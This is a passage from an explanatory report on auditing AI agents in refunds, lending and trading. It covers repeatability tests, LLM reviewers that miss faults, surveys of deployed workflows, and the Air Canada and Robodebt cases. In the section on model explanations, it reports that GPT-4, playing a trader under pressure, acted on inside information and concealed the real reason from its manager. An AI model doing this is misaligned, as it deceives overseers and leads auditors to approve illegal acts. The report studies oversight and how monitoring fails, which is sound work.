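Fixed procedures have the same problem if an organisation keeps only the latest version. Han's credit example, in which a refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, used an ordinary statistical formula, not a language model. Until it is refitted, the formula always gives the same score for the same application. Han fitted it to 5,808 past applications, then refitted it to 7,745 and compared the two versions on 1,937 others. They were almost equally accurate overall, but 23 decisions changed.

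The applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 under the old version to 0.5488 under the new one. The lender refused anyone at 0.55 or above, so the old version refused the applicant and the new one referred the case to a person. Each version gave the same answer in all ten runs, so both would have scored perfectly on a test of current repeatability.

All 23 changed decisions had original scores within 0.0161 of a cutoff. A lender could therefore identify the applicants whose decisions are most likely to change before it installs a refresh. Keeping the old version solved the replay problem, because that version reproduced the refusal. It also let Han test the stated reasons by changing one fact at a time. Each of three such changes brought the score below 0.55, as expected if the reasons were correct.

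A lender can keep an old formula in a small file but usually can't keep a copy of a hosted language model, so it has good reason to use fixed procedures for steps it may have to rerun years later.

### Agents that repeat themselves because they treat every case alike

In Han's most worrying result, the small Llama model reproduced every verdict and every word of its output on 32 real credit applications at temperature zero. It approved all 32, including 12 that the older credit formula had refused.

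To detect this, Han measures how far verdicts vary between cases. If $q_v$ is the share of cases that get verdict $v$, and there are $L$ possible verdicts, the measure is

$$D = -\frac{\sum_v q_v \log q_v}{\log L}$$

The score is 0 if every case gets the same verdict and 1 if the cases divide evenly among all the verdicts. The Llama model scored 0.

Longer chains of agents also drifted towards a single answer. With 50 agents and no set temperature, the small Llama model refused 30 of the 32 applications, while a larger version referred 30 of them to a person. Both models scored 0.213 on the measure. In the invented cases, repeatability fell to 0.75 with five agents and recovered to 0.88 with forty, but the forty-agent chain escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a single agent had cleared.

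These were small models that a bank is unlikely to choose for lending, but the flaw in the test applies to any model, because a refund agent that pays everyone will also pass a repeatability check. Giving nearly every case the same verdict doesn't prove that the agent is failing either, since a shop that receives mostly valid claims should approve most of them. The shop should therefore replay a set of cases that includes both clear refunds and clear refusals, and compare the agent's answers with those of experienced staff.

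Repeatability also can't show which design is right. At temperature zero, Han's single agent and ten-agent chain each repeated their own verdicts perfectly on the invented cases, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of 32. Adding agents had changed the lending and trading verdicts even though nobody had edited the bank's policy.

### What a reviewer misses without the steps

Most organisations will review far more cases than they replay, and many will use a language model as the reviewer. Mohammadi's simulated refund desk showed that such a reviewer can't detect a skipped eligibility check from the customer's request and the reply alone. It also showed how easily an organisation could mistakenly believe that the reviewer can detect one.

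Given only the request and reply, the reviewer flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs for each of four fault types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so these rates don't show that it could detect the faults. It tended to flag refunds in general, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

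$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}$$

For those four types, $\Delta$ was zero. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the apparent detection rate fell to between 20% and 26%, and $\Delta$ was still zero. An organisation can run the same comparison by planting a few faults in cases it knows to be correct.

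The reviewer's instructions also matter. $\Delta$ for these faults was 0.69 when the reviewer saw every step but had to judge only the reply, and 1.00 when it had to check each step.

That perfect result came from planted faults, and the reviewer did much worse on mistakes an agent made on its own. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, mostly when it should have passed the case to a person.

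| | Flagged among the 13 faulty cases | Flagged among the 47 others |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with the reply only | 11 | 18 |
| Reviewer told to check each step | 6 | 4 |

The reviewer that saw the steps raised far fewer false alarms but still missed more than half of the faults. The reviewer that saw only the reply found more of them, because an agent that stops early usually sends a different reply. The step reviewer also missed most of the invented promises, so a company would benefit from reviewing the steps and the reply separately.

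Ordinary code is the better check for many faults. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker caught every planted case of a missing eligibility check, an unauthorised amount, an invented product code or an early stop, and raised no false alarms on the correct runs. It couldn't detect invented promises because it doesn't examine the reply.

Checks written in code can also be too strict. Mohammadi later tried a rule that required the agent to call its tools in a set sequence. The rule caught all 50 cases in which the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 model-run cases that the original checker had passed. An auditor should insist on a particular sequence only where the policy requires one.

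### Records that someone can find and trust

All of these reviews depend on complete logs, and comparing repeat runs won't reveal a gap in them. In another part of *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each record. The edited records still agreed perfectly, even after he deleted every call. Checking the records against a list of required tools revealed the gap in only half the runs, because the other half didn't require any tools. Comparing them with a separate log, made as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

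A shop already has a separate log of its most important step, the refund, in the payment provider's records. If the agent's records show one refund of $70 and the provider's show two, the shop should rely on the provider's.

Complete records are of little use if nobody can find anything in them. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built QuantHarness, a system in which agents write and test trading strategies. They had a language model audit 44 past runs using three versions of the records.

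| Records the auditor received | Required evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised, with descriptive names, links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, with numbers for names and no links | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The gap between 44 and zero overstates the value of organising the records. The auditor needed about 20 documents per run but could make only 12 lookups, and it could fetch several documents in one lookup only with the organised records. A replay counted only if the auditor found every document it needed. A patient person with the unorganised files might have replayed many of the runs. The final files alone would not have been enough, because they left out the intermediate steps.

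"Replayed" also has a limited meaning here. The software reran its tests on the strategy and checked whether the approved code was the code that went forward. It reused the reviewing model's saved recommendation instead of asking the model to judge the strategy again. The result therefore supports replaying the fixed steps of a workflow and keeping the output of the steps that depend on a model's judgment.

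In 14 of the runs, the researchers had altered the code after approval and switched off the check that would have stopped it. The organised records let the auditor establish this by comparing fingerprints of the approved and final files. A refund desk can similarly compare the amount a manager approved with the amount the shop paid.

### Why a model's own reasons are weak evidence

The agent's explanation is the easiest record to collect, since anyone can ask for one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, ranks it as the weakest kind of evidence. The stronger kinds, in ascending order, are internal logs, reruns and tests, inspection of the model itself, and outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement.

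A model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. It has no log of its own computation to consult, so if asked to explain why Dana Ruiz was refused a loan, it could cite a short credit history that no step had used.

For example, Claude Opus 5 made one inconsistent decision in Han's test. Given the same file 30 times, it approved the applicant 29 times and once referred the applicant to a person, citing a single missed payment. The missed payment was in the file and was a defensible reason for the referral. But it was in the file in all 30 runs, so it can't by itself explain why one run came out differently.

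Models can also give false reasons. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure to perform. When given inside information, the model normally traded on it, then concealed the real reason from its manager. An auditor who relied on the model's report would have approved an illegal trade.

An explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. Khatchadourian suggests dividing the number of claims that the recorded evidence supports by the number that someone could check. The kettle reply might contain three claims: the customer bought the kettle 24 days ago, paid $70 and reported a fault. The order record supports the first two and the customer's message supports the third, so all three pass.

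That shows the reasons are true, but not that they produced the decision. To test their effect, the shop can change one fact and run the step again, as Han did with the old credit formula. For example, it could remove the words "trips the fuse" and see whether the label changes from "defective". With a language model, it would need to run each version of the text many times, and the result would apply only to the current model, which may not be the one that handled the case.

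### The audit record for the kettle refund

None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed kept all five kinds of record needed to reconstruct a trading decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The best studies kept three. A refund desk's decisions are easier to reconstruct because fixed steps need much less record-keeping.

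| Step and grade | What to keep | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message (open-ended) | Original message, prompt, model version and settings, every tool call with its result, the model's summary | Compare the summary with the message |
| Verify identity (fixed) | Rule version, the details compared, result | Rerun the rule |
| Fetch the order (fixed) | Customer number used, the order as it stood that day | Compare with the order system's own log |
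| Classify the reason (guided) | Permitted labels, prompt, model version and settings, the words relied on ("trips the fuse"), the label chosen | Ask an experienced clerk to classify the same message |
| Check the window (fixed) | Rule version, purchase and request dates, result | Rerun the rule: 24 days is within 30 |
| Compute the amount (fixed) | Rule version, list price, discount, result | Rerun the rule: $80 − $10 = $70 |
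| Pay (fixed, behind a gate) | Gate's rule version and result, any approver, order number, amount, provider's confirmation | Match it with the payment provider's record |
| Send the reply (guided) | Prompt, model version and settings, version of any fixed text, the message sent | Check every figure and promise against the other rows |

For a fixed step, the organization has to keep the old rule in a form that still runs. A note that "version 14" applied is useless if version 14 no longer exists. For a judged step, it has to record what the model saw and produced, because running the step again may give a different answer. An open-ended step needs the longest record, since the model chose which tools to call and nobody can infer the path from the design.

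Under Khatchadourian's protocol, the shop should also keep failed attempts separate from the retries that followed, or a later success will hide an earlier error. It should distinguish a run in which the agent called no tools from one whose log is missing. It should also store the values that tools returned as well as fingerprints of them, because a fingerprint can show that the order record changed but not that the price went from $80 to $70.

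A full record lets the shop correct a wrong decision. If the model filed the kettle under "changed mind", a clerk with the original message can see the mistake, change the label and rerun the saved rules to find that the shop owes the customer another $10.50. A full record doesn't make the decisions themselves better. In the *Policy-as-Skill* experiment, the records became complete but accuracy barely changed.

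Han argues that an organisation that can't keep enough evidence to account for a decision should delegate less of it. For a $70 refund, the message, the label and a clerk's second opinion are probably enough evidence. A lender that has to state its exact grounds for refusing a loan needs more. If it can't keep the model that made the judgement, it has a strong case for leaving the refusal to a saved rule or a person.

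## Surveys and counts of how deployed workflows are built

Most teams that run agents in production set the order of the steps in advance and let the model make decisions within each step. It is less clear how often a person checks the model's work, because teams report frequent checks but few of the workflows people share online contain an approval step.

### What production teams report

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). All 20 teams had real users, although six were still running pilots. The main survey results cover 86 agents that were in production or being piloted.

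Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which the builders define the sequence of tasks. Only one let its agent explore freely. That agent moves program code to a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in an isolated copy of the system. Automated tests check its changes before they go live, and teams that handle refunds seldom have tests that good.

One of the teams automates getting an insurer's approval for a patient's treatment. Its agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it decides how to carry out each task. Reviewing medical necessity needs judgement, while much of the coverage lookup could probably run as code.

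This team can't quickly tell whether the agent was right, and may learn of a mistake only when someone loses money or a patient's approval comes late. A second model therefore scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, the experts would miss wrong answers that the second model scored highly.

In the survey, 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 of the 86 responses covered this question, so the 68% is about 41 agents.

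A limit of ten steps is a weak safeguard by itself. The kettle refund has eight steps, so an agent under that limit could pay the customer before anyone looked at the case. It matters more whether a person intervenes before the payment.

Teams limited their agents mainly because they couldn't otherwise make them reliable enough. They lacked good test sets, saw more errors as tasks became more complex, and had to fit the agents into old systems with existing security and compliance rules. Some set step limits because the model's plans varied from run to run or took too long. For agents that deal with outsiders, teams also cited trust and the consequences of mistakes. Six teams gave their agents read-only access.

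Few respondents ranked compliance as their main challenge. Of the 29 people who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% put transparency and governance first. Most respondents were engineers, and a bank's compliance department might have answered differently.

Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and present the results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. Even if the 20 teams had been a random sample, the true share with structured workflows could be from about 58% to 92%. Pan and colleagues also looked for successful deployments, so the study can't show whether structure made them succeed, because failed projects may have used structured workflows just as often.

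### What 6,003 shared workflows contain

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined the workflows themselves. They collected 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box, or node, does one thing, such as calling a language model, testing a condition or sending an email. Because n8n stores every workflow as a file that lists the nodes and their connections, the researchers could trace where a model's output goes:

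1. They labelled the nodes that call a model, act on an outside service, apply logic or validation, or wait for a person's approval.
2. From each model node, they followed the connections forward for up to six nodes, looking for an outside action.
3. If they found one, they recorded what lay on the way to it.
4. They gave each workflow a single label. One path with human approval was enough to label the whole workflow "human-gated". Failing that, one path with logic or validation made it "logic-gated".

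| What lies between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or validation, but no human approval | 2,509 | 42% |
| Neither logic nor approval | 1,592 | 27% |
| Human approval | 167 | 3% |
| The researchers found no path to an outside action | 1,363 | 23% |
| The researchers couldn't trace a model node | 372 | 6% |

The labelling rule makes the workflows look more tightly controlled than they are. A workflow that requires a manager to approve each refund but lets the model email customers directly would count as human-gated, although nobody approves the emails. The 27% similarly leaves out any workflow with one direct path and one path through logic.

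The "logic or validation" category is also broad. It includes a node that rejects refunds over $100, but also one that only chooses whether to send a message by Slack, a workplace chat service, or by email. The share of workflows that test the model's answer may therefore be well below 42%.

Only 684 workflows, or 11%, had error handling that Tang and colleagues could link to a model's output. Most of it was simple settings, such as retrying after a failure. Those settings help when a node crashes, but not when a model returns a wrong answer in the right format.

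### An invoice that passes every check

One of the templates, which tracks invoices, uses such checks extensively. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, and software converts the image or document into text. Claude then extracts details such as the vendor, total and amount due. Code tidies Claude's answer, confirms that the fields are readable and puts the numbers into a standard form. The code then looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing database records. If the case is ambiguous, the workflow asks a person on Slack to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it.

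This design is fairly careful, and Claude never updates the database directly. But suppose the invoice is for $1,850 and the text conversion produces $1,350. Claude copies the wrong figure, which is still a valid number. If the invoice is new, the duplicate check finds no match, and the case may not look ambiguous. The database then shows $500 too little.

Tang and colleagues make the same general point, that these checks catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data but do not fully compare the extracted values with the invoice. A business could compare the total with its own purchase order or have code add up the line items. A human reviewer would help only if the workflow sent them the case and they looked at the original document.

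Another template in the study has a better approval step. A model improves a draft, and a person then approves or rejects it by Slack or email. If nobody replies in time, the workflow passes the request to a manager. A refund desk needs a similar rule for unanswered requests, because a customer can be owed money while the request waits in an employee's inbox.

### Autonomy and stop controls on enterprise platforms

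*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including 13 enterprise platforms such as n8n and Salesforce's Agentforce. It uses the five levels of autonomy, from operator to observer.

Agents on enterprise platforms had low autonomy during design and often much higher autonomy once deployed. During design, a person chooses the triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with a model's help, which corresponds to levels 1 and 2. After deployment, agents on six of the platforms could run at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a changed database record can start them, and they can work without human involvement.

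HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. A shop that tested its refund agent with approvals on would learn little about how the agent behaves without them.

These levels measure only human involvement, so high levels are consistent with the structured workflows that Pan and colleagues found. The rules in those workflows matter more at high levels, because there may be nobody watching when a rule is wrong.

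Twenty of the 30 agents had documented ways for users to pause or stop them. The researchers could find none for four agents that run autonomously, three of which were enterprise platforms (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A shop with a faulty refund agent might then have to switch off its delivery-tracking agent too.

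Staufer and colleagues relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the products, so a missing entry may mean only that the company hadn't documented a control. A shop can check whether it can stop the agent mid-task by trying to stop a test refund halfway. It should also be able to block the agent's access at the payment provider, which works regardless of the platform's own controls.

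### Why the pictures differ

The findings from the interviews and the n8n templates are more similar than they look from the headline figures, because an n8n workflow is itself a set path, although some of its nodes contain an agent that picks its own tools. The two studies differ mainly on human involvement, which most surveyed builders reported but only 3% of templates included.

Part of the difference comes from who built the workflows. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams worked at late-stage or mature organisations, and all were accountable to users. By contrast, people share n8n templates as examples to adapt, and whoever downloads one may add an approval step. Many templates also do low-stakes work. The most common task was generating text, such as social media posts and reports, and few people would want to approve every summary a model posts to their own Slack channel.

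The studies also counted different things. Builders described how people work with their agents, such as when engineers read an agent's recommendation and then act on it themselves. Tang and colleagues could see only approvals built into the workflow. If a workflow saves a reply as a Gmail draft, a person still decides whether to send it, but the workflow file contains no approval node.

People can overstate how closely they supervise an agent. A manager who approves 500 refunds in a row, each within two seconds, isn't really reviewing them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration suggests. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. An organisation can also test reviewers with proposals that contain deliberate mistakes, making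 sure the action is blocked even if someone approves it.

In usage data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 73% of nearly a million tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers had built around the model. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and only a few per cent were for customer service.

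Anthropic also found that people rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Letting an agent run and interrupting it when needed suits programming, where most changes are easy to undo, better than refunds, where an interruption after the payment comes too late.

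None of these studies measured how often the workflows made mistakes, so they can't show whether the 16 structured workflows decided more cases correctly than the other four, or whether human approval prevented any errors in the 167 templates that included it.

### Whether the pattern has moved since 2025

More organisations now use agents, and some give them real authority, but there is little sign that most have stopped reviewing the agents' work. No newer survey seems to have repeated the question about structured workflows. Half of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all of which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

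In Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey published in August, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of technology workers using agents rose from 31% to 59%, but that 63% rarely or never let them run without human intervention. Salivio's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that in the same survey of 1,100 people, 60% said their agents couldn't make unapproved system changes.

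Senior leaders describe agents with more authority and less consistent controls than developers do. In a survey by the consultancy EY of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. These answers are compatible with the developers', since a company can let one agent approve purchases and tightly restrict the others.

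One survey, reported by Plumb (2026) in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, points towards more human review. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let agents change live software or systems after automated tests alone, or were building towards this, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

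Company policy rarely changes that much in a month, and the July and August surveys had different respondents. The August survey had only 140, who chose to take part. The fall also appeared among people with the final say on buying AI, so the change in respondents may not explain all of it. A more useful result is that 61% of those who test agents before release had seen at least one agent pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers.

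Recent interviews also suggest that companies still keep agents within set limits. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about software development. Every company that let agents do bounded tasks on their own still had a person verify the results. One safety-regulated company had built an experimental agent system to assess risks. Safety work required documented limits on the system's behaviour, but the company couldn't provide them because the output varied.

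The most relevant evidence for regulated decisions may come from a 2026 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The survey covers agents, and Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expected results by the end of the year. In their 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and another 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Those figures cover every kind of AI, including ordinary statistical models, so a rise in 2026 wouldn't necessarily mean that firms had given language models more freedom.

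## When the answer or the rule was wrong: Air Canada and Robodebt

Legal disputes can show in detail what happens when a workflow gives somebody the wrong answer, because a court or public inquiry can demand an organisation's records. Surveys of how organisations build their workflows don't show this. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website misstated the airline's refund policy to a passenger. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme ran people's earnings through a fixed procedure and demanded at least A$1.76 billion that the government had no legal basis to claim. Nobody has shown that either system used a language model, and a fixed script may have caused the Air Canada error too.

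### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't consider requests after travel.

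Moffatt paid full price, C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the lower fare on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund. It pointed to the link and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

Even the correct page didn't make clear whether Moffatt's request about the return flight came "after travel". Moffatt applied after the outbound flight but a day before the return flight, which was on a separate ticket. The tribunal didn't discuss this question, but a programmer coding the policy would have had to ask it.

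Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", a phrase people often wrongly attribute to the airline. It called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

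Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a business serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the linked page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
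| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know which part of a website is accurate |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The tribunal explained its finding of negligence least. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, points out that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had not been careless even though the answer was wrong. Air Canada offered no such evidence, and it relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. Because the tribunal had no evidence of testing, its decision doesn't show how much would have been enough. A business that keeps its test results would be better able to argue that it tested enough.

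Courts also held companies to what their machines did before chatbots existed. Sookman cites a US case in which a court bound an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. Harder questions remain open, such as whether the company that built a faulty AI system owes anything to its client's customers, and a small-claims tribunal is unlikely to settle them.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, but it made two addition errors. The decision gives the total for the two tickets as C$1,630.36, when they cost C$1,640.36. It gives the outbound bereavement fare as C$474.23, but with the taxes and charges it lists, that fare comes to C$464.23. Both errors favoured the airline, and without them the damages would have been C$670.88. A person made these errors, and addition is the kind of step that code does best. Anyone can find them because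 the decision gives every figure that went into the total.

### Whether fixed text would have prevented it

The tribunal had no evidence of whether a language model had invented the refund policy, because Air Canada did not tell it how the chatbot worked. Many people assumed that one had, since language models are known to make up such answers. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that an airline spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. *A Word of Caution*, a note from the law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to scripted answers, one of which was wrong or out of date.

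The step that failed was the reply, which misstated when a passenger could apply. For the kettle shop, the remedy was to have code insert approved wording. But if Air Canada's chatbot did use a script, its wording was already fixed, and every passenger who triggered that answer got the same wrong deadline.

Fixed text needs a reliable source. Air Canada stated one policy in two places, with nothing to keep the statements consistent. It could have stored the application deadline once and had both the web page and the chatbot use that entry. One person would then be responsible for the entry, and the airline could test the chatbot with the question "Can I apply after my flight?" whenever the policy changed.

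The system would still have to choose which text to send. An airline has several refund policies, and a passenger who writes "my grandmother died and I've already flown" might get the one for cancelled flights. A language model would probably choose the right policy more often than keyword matching would, but it could still pick the wrong one. The reply should name the policy it describes, so that the passenger has a chance of noticing a mistake.

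The airline could also have put things right in February 2023, when an employee had the screenshot and agreed that it was misleading. A workflow could send every such complaint to someone with the power to honour what the chatbot said. Honouring it then would have cost Air Canada less than it eventually paid and avoided a case that made international news.

### How averaging created a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone with irregular work can be entitled to nothing in one fortnight and to the full payment in the next. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how Robodebt looked for people who had received too much:

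1. Software took a person's employment income from tax records, which usually covered a much longer period than a fortnight.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline.
4. If the person didn't supply enough evidence, it assumed that they had earned the average in every fortnight.
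5. It sent a notice demanding repayment of the difference.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, which is A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, the second half of Australia's financial year. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These benefit figures are invented to keep the sums simple.)

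| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she received in benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | Not relevant, as she made no claim | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435. She had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

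Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have cleared this woman if her employer had told the tax office that the job lasted from July to December, because the software often averaged over the period the employer gave. But employers could give the whole financial year instead. People with short-term or irregular work were therefore the most likely to be accused, and they are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

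An outsider could spot the flaw in income averaging from a description of the method. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about it in 2017. He recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

### How missing evidence became proof of a debt

Before Robodebt, the department already compared tax records with reported income, and staff used mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payments. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From September 2016, the department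 sent 20,000 notices a week.

Disproving a debt was often hard. The letters asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many former recipients had moved and never got a letter.

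Even if people replied and confirmed that an annual figure was correct, the system could average it and bill them. The letter didn't warn them of this, and the debt notice didn't explain the calculation.

The department had good reason to expect that averaging would become the normal outcome, because only about 40% of people made contact in pilots in 2015. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

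In the childcare example, the first row of the policy officer's decision table covered missing figures, and the answer was to ask for them. Robodebt's designers filled in that row differently, so that a missing figure produced a debt. A lawful version could have been just as fixed:

```
if has_payslips or has_evidence_of_steady_pay:
    debt = benefit_paid - benefit_due
else:
    ask_employer_for_payslips()    # and raise no debt yet
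```

The last line is expensive because someone has to contact employers and read what they send back. Robodebt was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

Human involvement alone wouldn't have prevented the false debts. During 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data if a person didn't respond. The same rule produced the same kind of false debt, and a language model instructed to average that data would have produced it too.

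### Four years of warnings

Colorado's programmers put wrong rules into a benefits system mostly by accident, but in Australia lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, kept averaging in its plans. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

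News outlets were widely reporting wrong debts by the end of 2016. By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The department corrected those debts and didn't appeal, but it kept averaging other recipients' income. Because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, other recipients couldn't easily learn that people had successfully challenged averaging.

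Correcting cases one at a time can hide a faulty rule. If a refund desk pays every customer who complains but leaves the rule unchanged, those who don't complain will still be out of pocket. Whenever the desk upholds a complaint about a step fixed in code, it should check whether the code would treat other customers the same way and, if so, search for them.

An outside review also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system's business rules accurately reflected the law. Officials had given the Ombudsman a misleading account of the earlier legal advice. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An auditor who relies on an organisation's own reading of the law can confirm that the software follows that reading, but needs independent legal advice to know whether the reading is right.

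In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging wasn't permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The scheme ended only after two recipients went to court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as nil in the hope of ending the proceedings. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who confirmed in September that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, and the following week it consented to a court declaration that the debt in the second case was invalid.

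### Who answered for Robodebt

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son had died by suicide after receiving a demand for a debt she says he didn't owe.

Compensation came in stages:

| Date | What the government agreed or had to do |
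|---|---|
| From July 2020 | Refund about A$751 million and cancel unpaid debts that relied on averaging |
| June 2021 | Pay A$112 million to settle a class action, including legal costs |
| June 2026 | Pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation |

The judge in the 2021 settlement, Bernard Murphy, found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought that a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained and published many thousands of documents, including many that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), these documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that their conduct was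 unlawful and likely to cause harm, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both. The government settled before a court decided the claim.

The Robodebt program's own records could show how it calculated a debt, but the evidence of who had known that the calculation was unlawful was in emails, minutes and legal advice. An organisation that turns a policy into code should keep the legal advice alongside the rule, including any advice that the rule was wrong.

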